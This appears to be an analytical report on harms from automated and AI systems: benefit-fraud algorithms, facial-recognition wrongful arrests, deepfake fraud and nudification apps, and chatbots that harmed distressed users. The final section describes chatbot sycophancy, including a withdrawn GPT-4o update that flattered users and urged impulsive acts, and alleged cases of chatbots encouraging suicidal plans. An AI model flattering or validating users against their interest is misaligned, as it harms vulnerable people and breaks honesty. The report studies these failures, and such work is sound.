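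Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the agency still used a flawed method. In 72% of the overturned staff cases, it had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden a job in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

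A person whose case was overturned was not necessarily innocent. Michigan's agency dropped the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a week-by-week record of wages, and many employers would not. But a government that accuses someone of fraud has to show that it happened, and Michigan could not do that in these cases.

The $47 million system had other faults besides averaging. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that it failed to import some data properly and therefore often accused people based on incomplete information.

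Appeals were too slow to correct so many errors. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Many people may never have appealed, because the agency did not properly tell them why it had accused them. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. On its own, that figure is weak evidence about people who did not appeal, since those with a good defence are more likely to appeal.

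Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, a month after Robodebt began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule did as much damage as the software. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance. If a parent had failed to pay or document a small part of the childcare costs, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

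From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model trained on earlier cases. It scored applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. However, many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, so the model explains only part of the scandal.

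The demands affected tens of thousands of families over more than a decade, and some lost their homes. Error rates are hard to define here because many parents had made real but minor mistakes, and the main injustice was the penalty. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Recognised victims could receive at least €30,000. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had lost a job over Robodebt, while the entire Dutch government had resigned.

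### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Police use facial recognition to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces, such as mugshots. The software looks for similar faces, which it can find even when the culprit is not in the database. If the database holds ten million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, a single search will return about ten innocent people and at most one culprit.

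In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler explain how a match like this can lead to an arrest. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented some of the people arrested. Police put the matched person's photo in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect. The witness then picks the person the software matched for their resemblance to the suspect, and police treat this as separate confirmation. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases, the only check was an officer's comparison of the two photos.

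Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on an email list for investigators had run a security camera image through facial recognition software and sent back her name. Detectives didn't check whether she could have been in Maryland, and they didn't tell the court that the identification came from software.

She is the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes another arrest, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, over a bad cheque presented in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. That makes at least 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by November 2026. The total may be 16, because the AI Incident Database also includes Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's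 list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

These totals are minimums, because people can't report a false match they never learn about. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that police have only limited duties to disclose their use of the technology. A person may be released after a night in custody, or plead guilty to a lesser charge, without learning that software picked them out. Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU didn't add her to its list until 2026. There is also no public record of how many searches lead to arrests, so researchers can't calculate an error rate.

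Better software would help, but probably less than better police work. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reported in 2025 that nine of the ten people then known to have been wrongly accused through facial recognition were Black, and several studies have found more false matches for people of colour. The best algorithms now show much smaller differences between groups. But police could have noticed without any software that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when they arrested her and the suspect visibly was not, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man they were looking for.

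Written policies often failed too. According to Right on Crime, a group that campaigns on criminal justice, police in Orlando had a rule that a match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest, but a wrongful arrest still followed. The police department in Osorio's case had a similar policy.

Detroit went further in a 2024 legal settlement, which bars its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that facial recognition searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023. The ACLU lists three wrongful arrests in Detroit between 2019 and February 2023 and none since, which is encouraging, though the numbers are very small. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the constitution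 forbids arrests based on an AI match alone.

### Whether simple rules count as AI

Facial recognition and risk models that learn from old cases are AI by almost any definition. Robodebt is much harder to classify because its central step was dividing one number by another. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said it was "not technically an AI system". MiDAS seems to have mostly applied fixed rules to wage and benefit records.

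*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries from the AI Incident Database, which requires that an AI system be involved. If Robodebt and MiDAS counted as AI, they would add only two entries to a collection of that size, or about 0.2%, but those entries would cover more than 470,000 people. The number of people per entry also varies within the database. One entry names seven people arrested after facial recognition searches, while the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* lists a separate entry for a single arrest in Kentucky.

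There are good reasons to include the simple systems. People who are falsely accused need the same things however the software works, such as a clear explanation and someone who can cancel the decision. Governments may also describe the same product as AI when they want to sound modern and as ordinary software when they want to avoid regulation. But a definition that covers every spreadsheet would make the record useless for studying AI in particular.

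Robodebt belongs in a record of how governments harm people through automation. But it is poor evidence that AI safety researchers studied the wrong machines, because it relied on a division sum, and none of their work on machine learning would have applied to that. The Dutch model and facial recognition are fairer tests of that claim.

### Systems that did not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI had largely skipped the question of whether the products worked at all. From a collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They included simple systems as well as machine learning, and sorted the causes into four groups.

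| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Predicting from a person's face whether they will commit crimes |
| The engineering is bad | An Idaho formula for disability support that used badly corrupted records |
| The product fails in use | Las Vegas police ran almost half their face searches on unsuitable photos |
| The seller misleads the buyer | A company sold "AI" accounting that human accountants mostly did by hand |

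In Britain in 2015, a testing company used voice recognition to find students who had paid someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The British government had no staff able to check the results, but it began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were false.

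Raji and colleagues found the same assumption, that the AI works, in different parts of the debate. They argued that people who worry about losing control of AI assume engineers can already get a system to pursue a stated goal, and that guidelines on misuse focus on criminals using products that work. Much fairness research also assumes that a system would be useful if it treated groups equally. For example, companies that audit hiring software often check that it selects enough people from each group, which even a test that ranks applicants at random can do, but they rarely check whether it can identify good employees.

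Raji and colleagues chose their 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the cases can't show what share of AI products work. They also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". That was easier to defend in 2022 than now, when AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Both worries can be justified at once, since one company can sell a useless fraud detector while another builds a system too capable to control.

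Robodebt is also an imperfect fit for the argument, because the software did the calculation its designers had asked for and so, in a narrow sense, worked. In Raji and colleagues' terms, it came closest to an impossible task, because a particular fortnight's pay can't be worked out from a year's total.

### Who neglected these failures

Researchers in AI fairness and accountability documented these failures for years, journalists obtained records that agencies had not published, and lawyers brought the cases that forced governments to respond. An academic who wrote about Robodebt's income averaging in 2017 recalls, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, that they could hardly believe the government was doing it.

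Funders who worried about the long-term future mostly left this work to others. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants did not prioritize benefit systems, although Michigan was still using MiDAS to accuse people that year and Robodebt was starting. This is part of what critics meant when they argued that long-term risks distracted from present harms. But leaving benefit systems to others was consistent with the purpose of a funder concerned with global catastrophes, such as Open Philanthropy.

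The officials running the systems have far less excuse. They had the data, legal advice and complaints, and they could have stopped using the systems at any time. The people harmed had little power to make them stop. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. If so, that would be one reason for agencies to put up with errors that mostly hurt people on benefits.

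### Whether more safety research would have helped

An official could have found the errors in MiDAS within a week, with no new science, by phoning ten people and their employers before the system went live. If 47.5% of decisions are wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.525¹⁰, or about one in 600. For the decisions the computer made alone, checking two or three would probably have been enough.

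Australia's inquiry also proposed remedies that mostly lay outside the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, only two of which deal directly with automated decisions. One is that the government consider a legal framework under which people can challenge such decisions and outside experts can inspect the rules. The other is a proposal for a body to audit the systems. Thirteen concern government lawyers and how they give advice, and ten concern the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and other ways of reviewing decisions.

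Researchers had useful advice. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, proposed in its submission to the inquiry that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions in a form that people can question. Had the government published a worked example of averaging in 2015, almost anyone with irregular work could have pointed out the mistake. But the government's lawyers had already raised a similar concern in private, so better advice would have achieved little without a way to make officials act on it.

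Requiring a human to approve each decision is not enough either. Humans took part in every facial recognition arrest and in 28,000 of Michigan's cases. In Idaho, the people who heard appeals thought they had no authority to question the formula's results. Reviewers can correct errors only if they can see the evidence, have time to check it and can overrule the computer. The agency also has to prove its accusation, because otherwise a person who no longer has a five-year-old payslip will lose the case.

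Welfare law scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the legal reforms give individuals better protection but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. A minister who has promised large savings from catching cheats still has a reason to ignore bad news about the software.

Given what people knew at the time, these failures deserved much more attention, mainly from auditors, courts and legislators. The harm was serious and already happening, and the remedies were known. Technical research matters more when nobody can check a system by hand. One worked example is enough to show the flaw in Robodebt, but a claimant can't redo the calculations of a model with billions of parameters. Methods for testing such models and explaining their decisions could help people contest an accusation, provided the law gives them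 a right to an explanation and someone independent to judge it.

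## Deepfake fraud and sexual images

Robodebt and MiDAS hurt people by producing wrong results, but AI systems can also cause harm when they do what their users want. A *deepfake* is an AI-generated image, video or recording that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Criminals use deepfakes to impersonate executives and relatives, and other people use them to make sexual images of classmates, colleagues and politicians. Both are *malicious use*, the deliberate use of AI to harm others.

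### Victims who never used the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, not the OECD's automated monitor. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest separately and then settled their disagreements. They recorded every failure that seemed to contribute to an incident, so some incidents appear in several rows of this table of the main categories.

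| Failure | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problems with how developers collected or used data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Failure to respect the norms of the situation | 36 | 7% |
| Improper use, such as a lawyer not checking citations | 23 | 5% |
| Weakness against adversarial prompting | 19 | 4% |
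| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

Undisclosed or unwelcome use means using AI where other people expected human work, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay. Adversarial prompting means tricking a model into misbehaving, which red-teaming researchers study closely. Only 19 incidents were recorded as involving adversarial prompting, so at least 179 of the 198 cases of malicious use had no recorded trick. The true number of incidents involving tricks could be higher, because news reports rarely explain how a criminal made a fake. But many of the people behind these cases probably had a tool that did what they asked, so making chatbots harder to trick would not have stopped them.

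Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. The largest category, with 178 cases, consisted almost entirely of impersonation and of people losing control over their work or likeness. In all but one of those cases, the victim was not the user. Li and colleagues point out that this weakens a normal check on companies. Deepfake victims are not customers, so they can't cancel a subscription as someone who gets bad answers can.

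Velázquez and colleagues found almost the opposite in 2024. In most of the 639 incidents they analysed, the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kinds of AI involved, since the earlier analysis covered all AI systems. A self-driving car that crashes may well hurt the person using it, whereas someone who makes a deepfake is rarely its victim. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) studied 35 incidents involving AI-generated speech, where most of the harm again fell on people who had not used the system. Rao and colleagues' figure of 22% for malicious use across all kinds of AI also fits this explanation.

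Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand. The two teams may also have defined users and bystanders differently. For example, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm could count as a user because they dealt with the system, or as a bystander because they did not choose to use it.

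### A fake finance chief and a school in Spain

In early 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The worker was suspicious until a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and then transferred the money. The AI Incident Database lists the loss as $25 million, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* puts it at $25.6 million. In May, when police had still not arrested anyone, the engineering company Arup identified itself as the victim.

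In 2023 students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, used a commercial *nudification* app to turn photos of clothed female classmates into fake nudes, which they shared in messaging groups. In July 2024 a youth court sentenced 15 of the students to a year's probation.

The Hong Kong fraud worked only because the employee believed the video was real. A phone call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have stopped it. In Almendralejo, it made little difference whether anyone thought the pictures were real, and the girls could have done nothing to prevent them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses the case to argue that protections aimed at an app's users can't help a child who never opened it. The app would have to refuse to make the image, or check that the person in the photo had agreed.

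### What fraud victims reported to the FBI

The 2025 edition of the FBI's annual report on internet crime was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. PPC Land gives the totals for AI and for all internet crime, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the totals for online fraud.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
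|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Online fraud | About 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| Complaints that referred to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Losses in the AI complaints equaled about 5% of all reported losses from online fraud. The average loss was almost the same as for online fraud in general, so these figures don't suggest that victims lose more when a scam uses AI. AI may still let criminals run more scams, but one year of data can't show that.

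Investment scams account for most of the AI losses, at $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion people lost to investment scams of all kinds. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million in total AI losses.

Not all of these losses came from deepfakes. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the scams also involved AI-generated social media profiles and identity documents. Some complaints may mention AI only because a scammer promised to use it to invest the victim's money. But victims can't mention AI if they never realise that a voice on the phone was fake, and the FBI said its figures could be too low.

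### Fake images that victims may never see

Sexual deepfakes are harder to count than deepfake fraud because someone can appear in a fake nude for years without knowing, while a fraud victim eventually notices the missing money.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, looked for the images instead of waiting for complaints. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or similar material. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

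The "one in six" figure rests partly on weak evidence. Only eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. All eight were women, and they made up about 3% of the female members. Another 22 members had their biography or portrait on a page that linked to a nudification tool, which doesn't show that anyone used the tool to make an image of them. Other results led to pages that no longer existed or may never have contained an image. The search would have missed anything in private message groups, where the pictures from Almendralejo circulated. Because politicians are much better known than most people, the figures can't be used to estimate how many other women are affected.

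Website traffic gives a rough idea of demand. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most popular nudification sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the European Union. Some will have been repeat visits or by people who made nothing, so the number of victims could be far lower, although one visitor can also make many images.

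### Too much coverage and too few complaints

Deepfakes probably take up too large a share of the incident databases. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report them because they are sensational and easy to understand. The sample contains about 3.5 times as many cases of malicious use as hallucinations, so a malicious case would only have to be 3.5 times as likely to reach a database for the two to be equally common in reality. The actual difference in reporting is probably much larger, because office hallucinations almost never reach a database.

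Press coverage and incident counts can also reinforce each other. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents such as deepfake scams had been rising steadily in the AI Incident Database. McGregor mentions that The Guardian relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". Because the database relies on press reports, such stories are partly based on earlier ones.

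Yet the databases also miss nearly all individual cases. Li and colleagues found 52 incidents with financial losses in their sample, which covers several years and many countries. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI in one year from one country. Even if only a tenth involved a deepfake, that would be more than 2,000. AARP notes that many fraud victims never report it. People in sexual images have even more reason not to complain, because a complaint may draw attention to the picture.

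The incident databases therefore show only that deepfake harm is real and takes certain typical forms. The FBI figures are much better evidence that AI-assisted fraud is common. Traffic to nudification sites suggests that sexual deepfakes are a large problem, but a survey of potential victims would be more informative than either traffic or news reports.

### Warnings about elections

The word *deepfake* comes from the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Public debate soon turned to the fear that a fake video of a candidate might decide an election. Some early writers took a broader view, including the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who warned in 2018 about sexual abuse and extortion as well as threats to democracy and national security.

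In 2019, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without consent. The Wall Street Journal described a fraud that year in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. On that evidence, anyone ranking the dangers should have listed sexual images as the most frequent and expected fraud, which had already worked, to spread as the tools became cheaper.

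Election deepfakes seem to have done less damage than many people expected, though they still deserved some attention because a single fake at the right moment could do enormous harm. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 78 election deepfakes by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that people could already lie with edited photos and misleading captions, and that the harder task was getting the lie in front of voters who would believe it. Li and colleagues think AI can still make some difference, and give the example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down American share prices in 2023.

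Political fakes are still prominent in the incident record. Li and colleagues counted 95 cases of political manipulation or interference, about twice as many as involved financial loss (52) or sexualisation (46). In February 2024, the month of the Hong Kong entry, the AI Incident Database also listed fake recordings of Keir Starmer and Imran Khan and a fake video about a plot to kill Emmanuel Macron. News outlets report fakes of national leaders even if nobody believes them but usually don't report fakes of schoolgirls, so the incident counts probably understate the gap between what people feared and what happened.

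### Detecting fakes and proving where a file came from

Much of the early money for technical solutions came from organisations worried about disinformation. In 2016, DARPA, the American military's research agency, began funding work to detect manipulated media. Facebook put $10 million into a detection contest that ended in 2020. The winning program correctly classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos, when guessing would have got about half right.

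Most detectors learn from examples of real and fake media, so they tend to do worse on fakes from a new generator. Detection is also harder when fakes are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company holds 100,000 video calls a year, one of which is a deepfake, and uses a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The detector will probably catch the fake, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and staff may well stop paying attention after the first few hundred.

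The other main approach is *provenance*, recording where a file came from. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how the file was made and edited, and other software can check the signature. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a group in 2021 to develop a common standard. Provenance helps a newspaper prove that its photo is genuine, but it is less useful against a scammer, who can choose a tool that attaches no record. Most genuine files also lack a record, so a missing one is weak evidence that a file is fake.

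Li and colleagues think detection and provenance can reduce scams, extortion and false news. Both are much less useful against sexual images. Li and colleagues cite Michelle Ding and Harini Suresh, who argue that such an image can be harmful even if everyone can tell it is fake. A European Union rule described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) has the same limitation. Since 2 December 2026, it has required companies to put a machine-readable mark on the output of older generative AI systems. Such a mark would not have helped the girls in Almendralejo, because the boys who shared the pictures already knew they were fake.

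### Europe's ban on nudification apps

On the same day, the European Union banned the supply and use of AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. General-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

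Earlier European rules mostly dealt with images after someone had made them. Shultz and colleagues criticise those rules for relying on victims to find and report the images, and for placing the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small sites, often based abroad. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but removal still comes after the harm has begun, whereas banning the tools could prevent it.

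On the first morning of the ban, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a past target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too soon to judge a law, but Ireland, which has to supervise many of the largest technology companies, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

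The sites mainly ask users to tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ban protects identifiable people, so this doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, and a journalist can't ethically find out by uploading a stranger's photo. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process pictures, or giving testers legal protection to use real photos donated for the purpose.

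Regulators can also press the mainstream companies whose services nudification sites depend on, such as Cloudflare and Google. Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of these sites. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these apps. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and make app stores, payment companies and website hosts responsible for checking their customers. That would help against operators who ignore European fines, since they have little reason to keep a site open if it can't take payments.

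### Where research would still help

Most of the gap is in enforcement. Banning an app advertised for undressing people in photos required no scientific discovery, and lawmakers had strong evidence of the problem seven years before the European ban. Punishing individual users is not enough. The court in Spain punished the boys, but that did not stop students at the next school from finding a similar app. Richards and colleagues found more generally that an identifiable culprit doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability.

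Whether fraud succeeds also depends heavily on ordinary precautions. A company can require a second employee to confirm any large transfer by calling a known number, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. These measures work equally well against deepfakes and human impersonators, so they remain useful as deepfakes improve.

Regulators can shut down a website, but they can't recall an *open-weight* model that people have already downloaded. The developer of such a model publishes the files needed to run and modify it, so anyone can copy them. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the incidents where Li and colleagues could identify the nudification tool, it was also built on an open model.

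AI safety researchers could contribute more here. If developers could build safeguards that survive modification, they could release open models without giving everyone a nudification tool. Such safeguards would help only with future models, since existing ones are already in circulation. The same research could also help prevent much more dangerous misuse, such as making weapons.

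## Chatbots that harmed distressed users

Chatbots can harm their users, sometimes by being too agreeable. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A sycophantic reply to a question about a spreadsheet is a bad answer, but agreeing with a user who believes that passing planes are stealing their thoughts can be dangerous.

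People had reason to worry about chatbots harming users long before modern AI. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

### How training can reward agreement

A chatbot first learns to predict text, and then developers train it on examples of good answers. Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

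P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. In a simplified version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability × e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and a smaller β shifts probability more strongly towards high-scoring answers.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and people prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons, which makes its score about 0.2 higher. If β is 1, training raises the rate of agreement only to 34%. If β is 0.1, the rate rises to 76%, so strong training can greatly increase agreement even when people prefer it only slightly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those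 with high scores.

Researchers measured sycophancy in language models as early as 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and that training on human feedback did not remove the tendency. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all of them (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched their own views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

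Later work suggests that human preferences only partly explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but the biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training, which often made little difference. The most sycophantic training data were sets of example answers, which developers choose.

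Removing obvious flattery from the data may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became sycophantic after training on preference data with no blatant examples of sycophancy. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time.

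### The first deaths and a withdrawn update

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on the app Chai about climate change for six weeks. His widow blamed the chatbot. A month earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the developer of the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

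In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses his case to show that a relationship can become dangerous even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. It also notes that the app did not direct him to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm.

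Chai, Replika and Character.AI offered chatbots that could act as friends or partners. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general assistant, but people confided in it too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

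The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

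Withdrawing the update did not solve the wider problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide two weeks before OpenAI released the update. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On the same day, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules.

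### What is alleged, admitted and found

By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
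| A Character.AI chatbot contributed to Setzer's death | His mother's lawsuit | Alleged; the company agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT encouraged Raine's suicidal plans | His parents' lawsuit | Alleged; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| ChatGPT reinforces delusions and coaches users to harm themselves or others | Eight states' lawsuits | Alleged |
| OpenAI released an overly sycophantic model without testing for sycophancy | OpenAI | Admitted |
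| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI | Admitted |
| AI assistants tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong | Sharma and colleagues | Found in experiments |

The experiments and OpenAI's admissions make it plausible that a chatbot could make someone's crisis worse, but neither they nor a settlement can establish what caused a particular death. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Even if it did, other replies in the same conversations could have done harm.

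The states' evidence may also be out of date. The Associated Press notes in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Chakarian (2026) described one such failure in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

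The states treated everyday harm and catastrophe as compatible concerns. Their lawsuits also cover AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's lawsuit refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

### Small percentages of a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or dependence. This table lists those shares, and the last column applies them to a billion weekly users.

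| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false alarms to detect most of the real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and about 40% of those would be false alarms.

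These estimates are unusually useful because, for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows the denominator. But they count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and many people were in distress before they opened the app. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them had been planning for five and a half weeks, a figure invented for illustration, about 0.15% of adults would have been planning in any given week. OpenAI's estimate could therefore be consistent with ChatGPT having no effect.

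The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT makes many of these people worse or helps them. To work out the harm, researchers would need to know how often it responds badly and what happens to users afterwards. OpenAI said that a new version of its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of undesirable responses in conversations about suicide by 65%, but did not publish the rate itself. If ChatGPT had previously mishandled 1% of 1.5 million cases a week, the improvement would have reduced the weekly number from 15,000 to 5,250.

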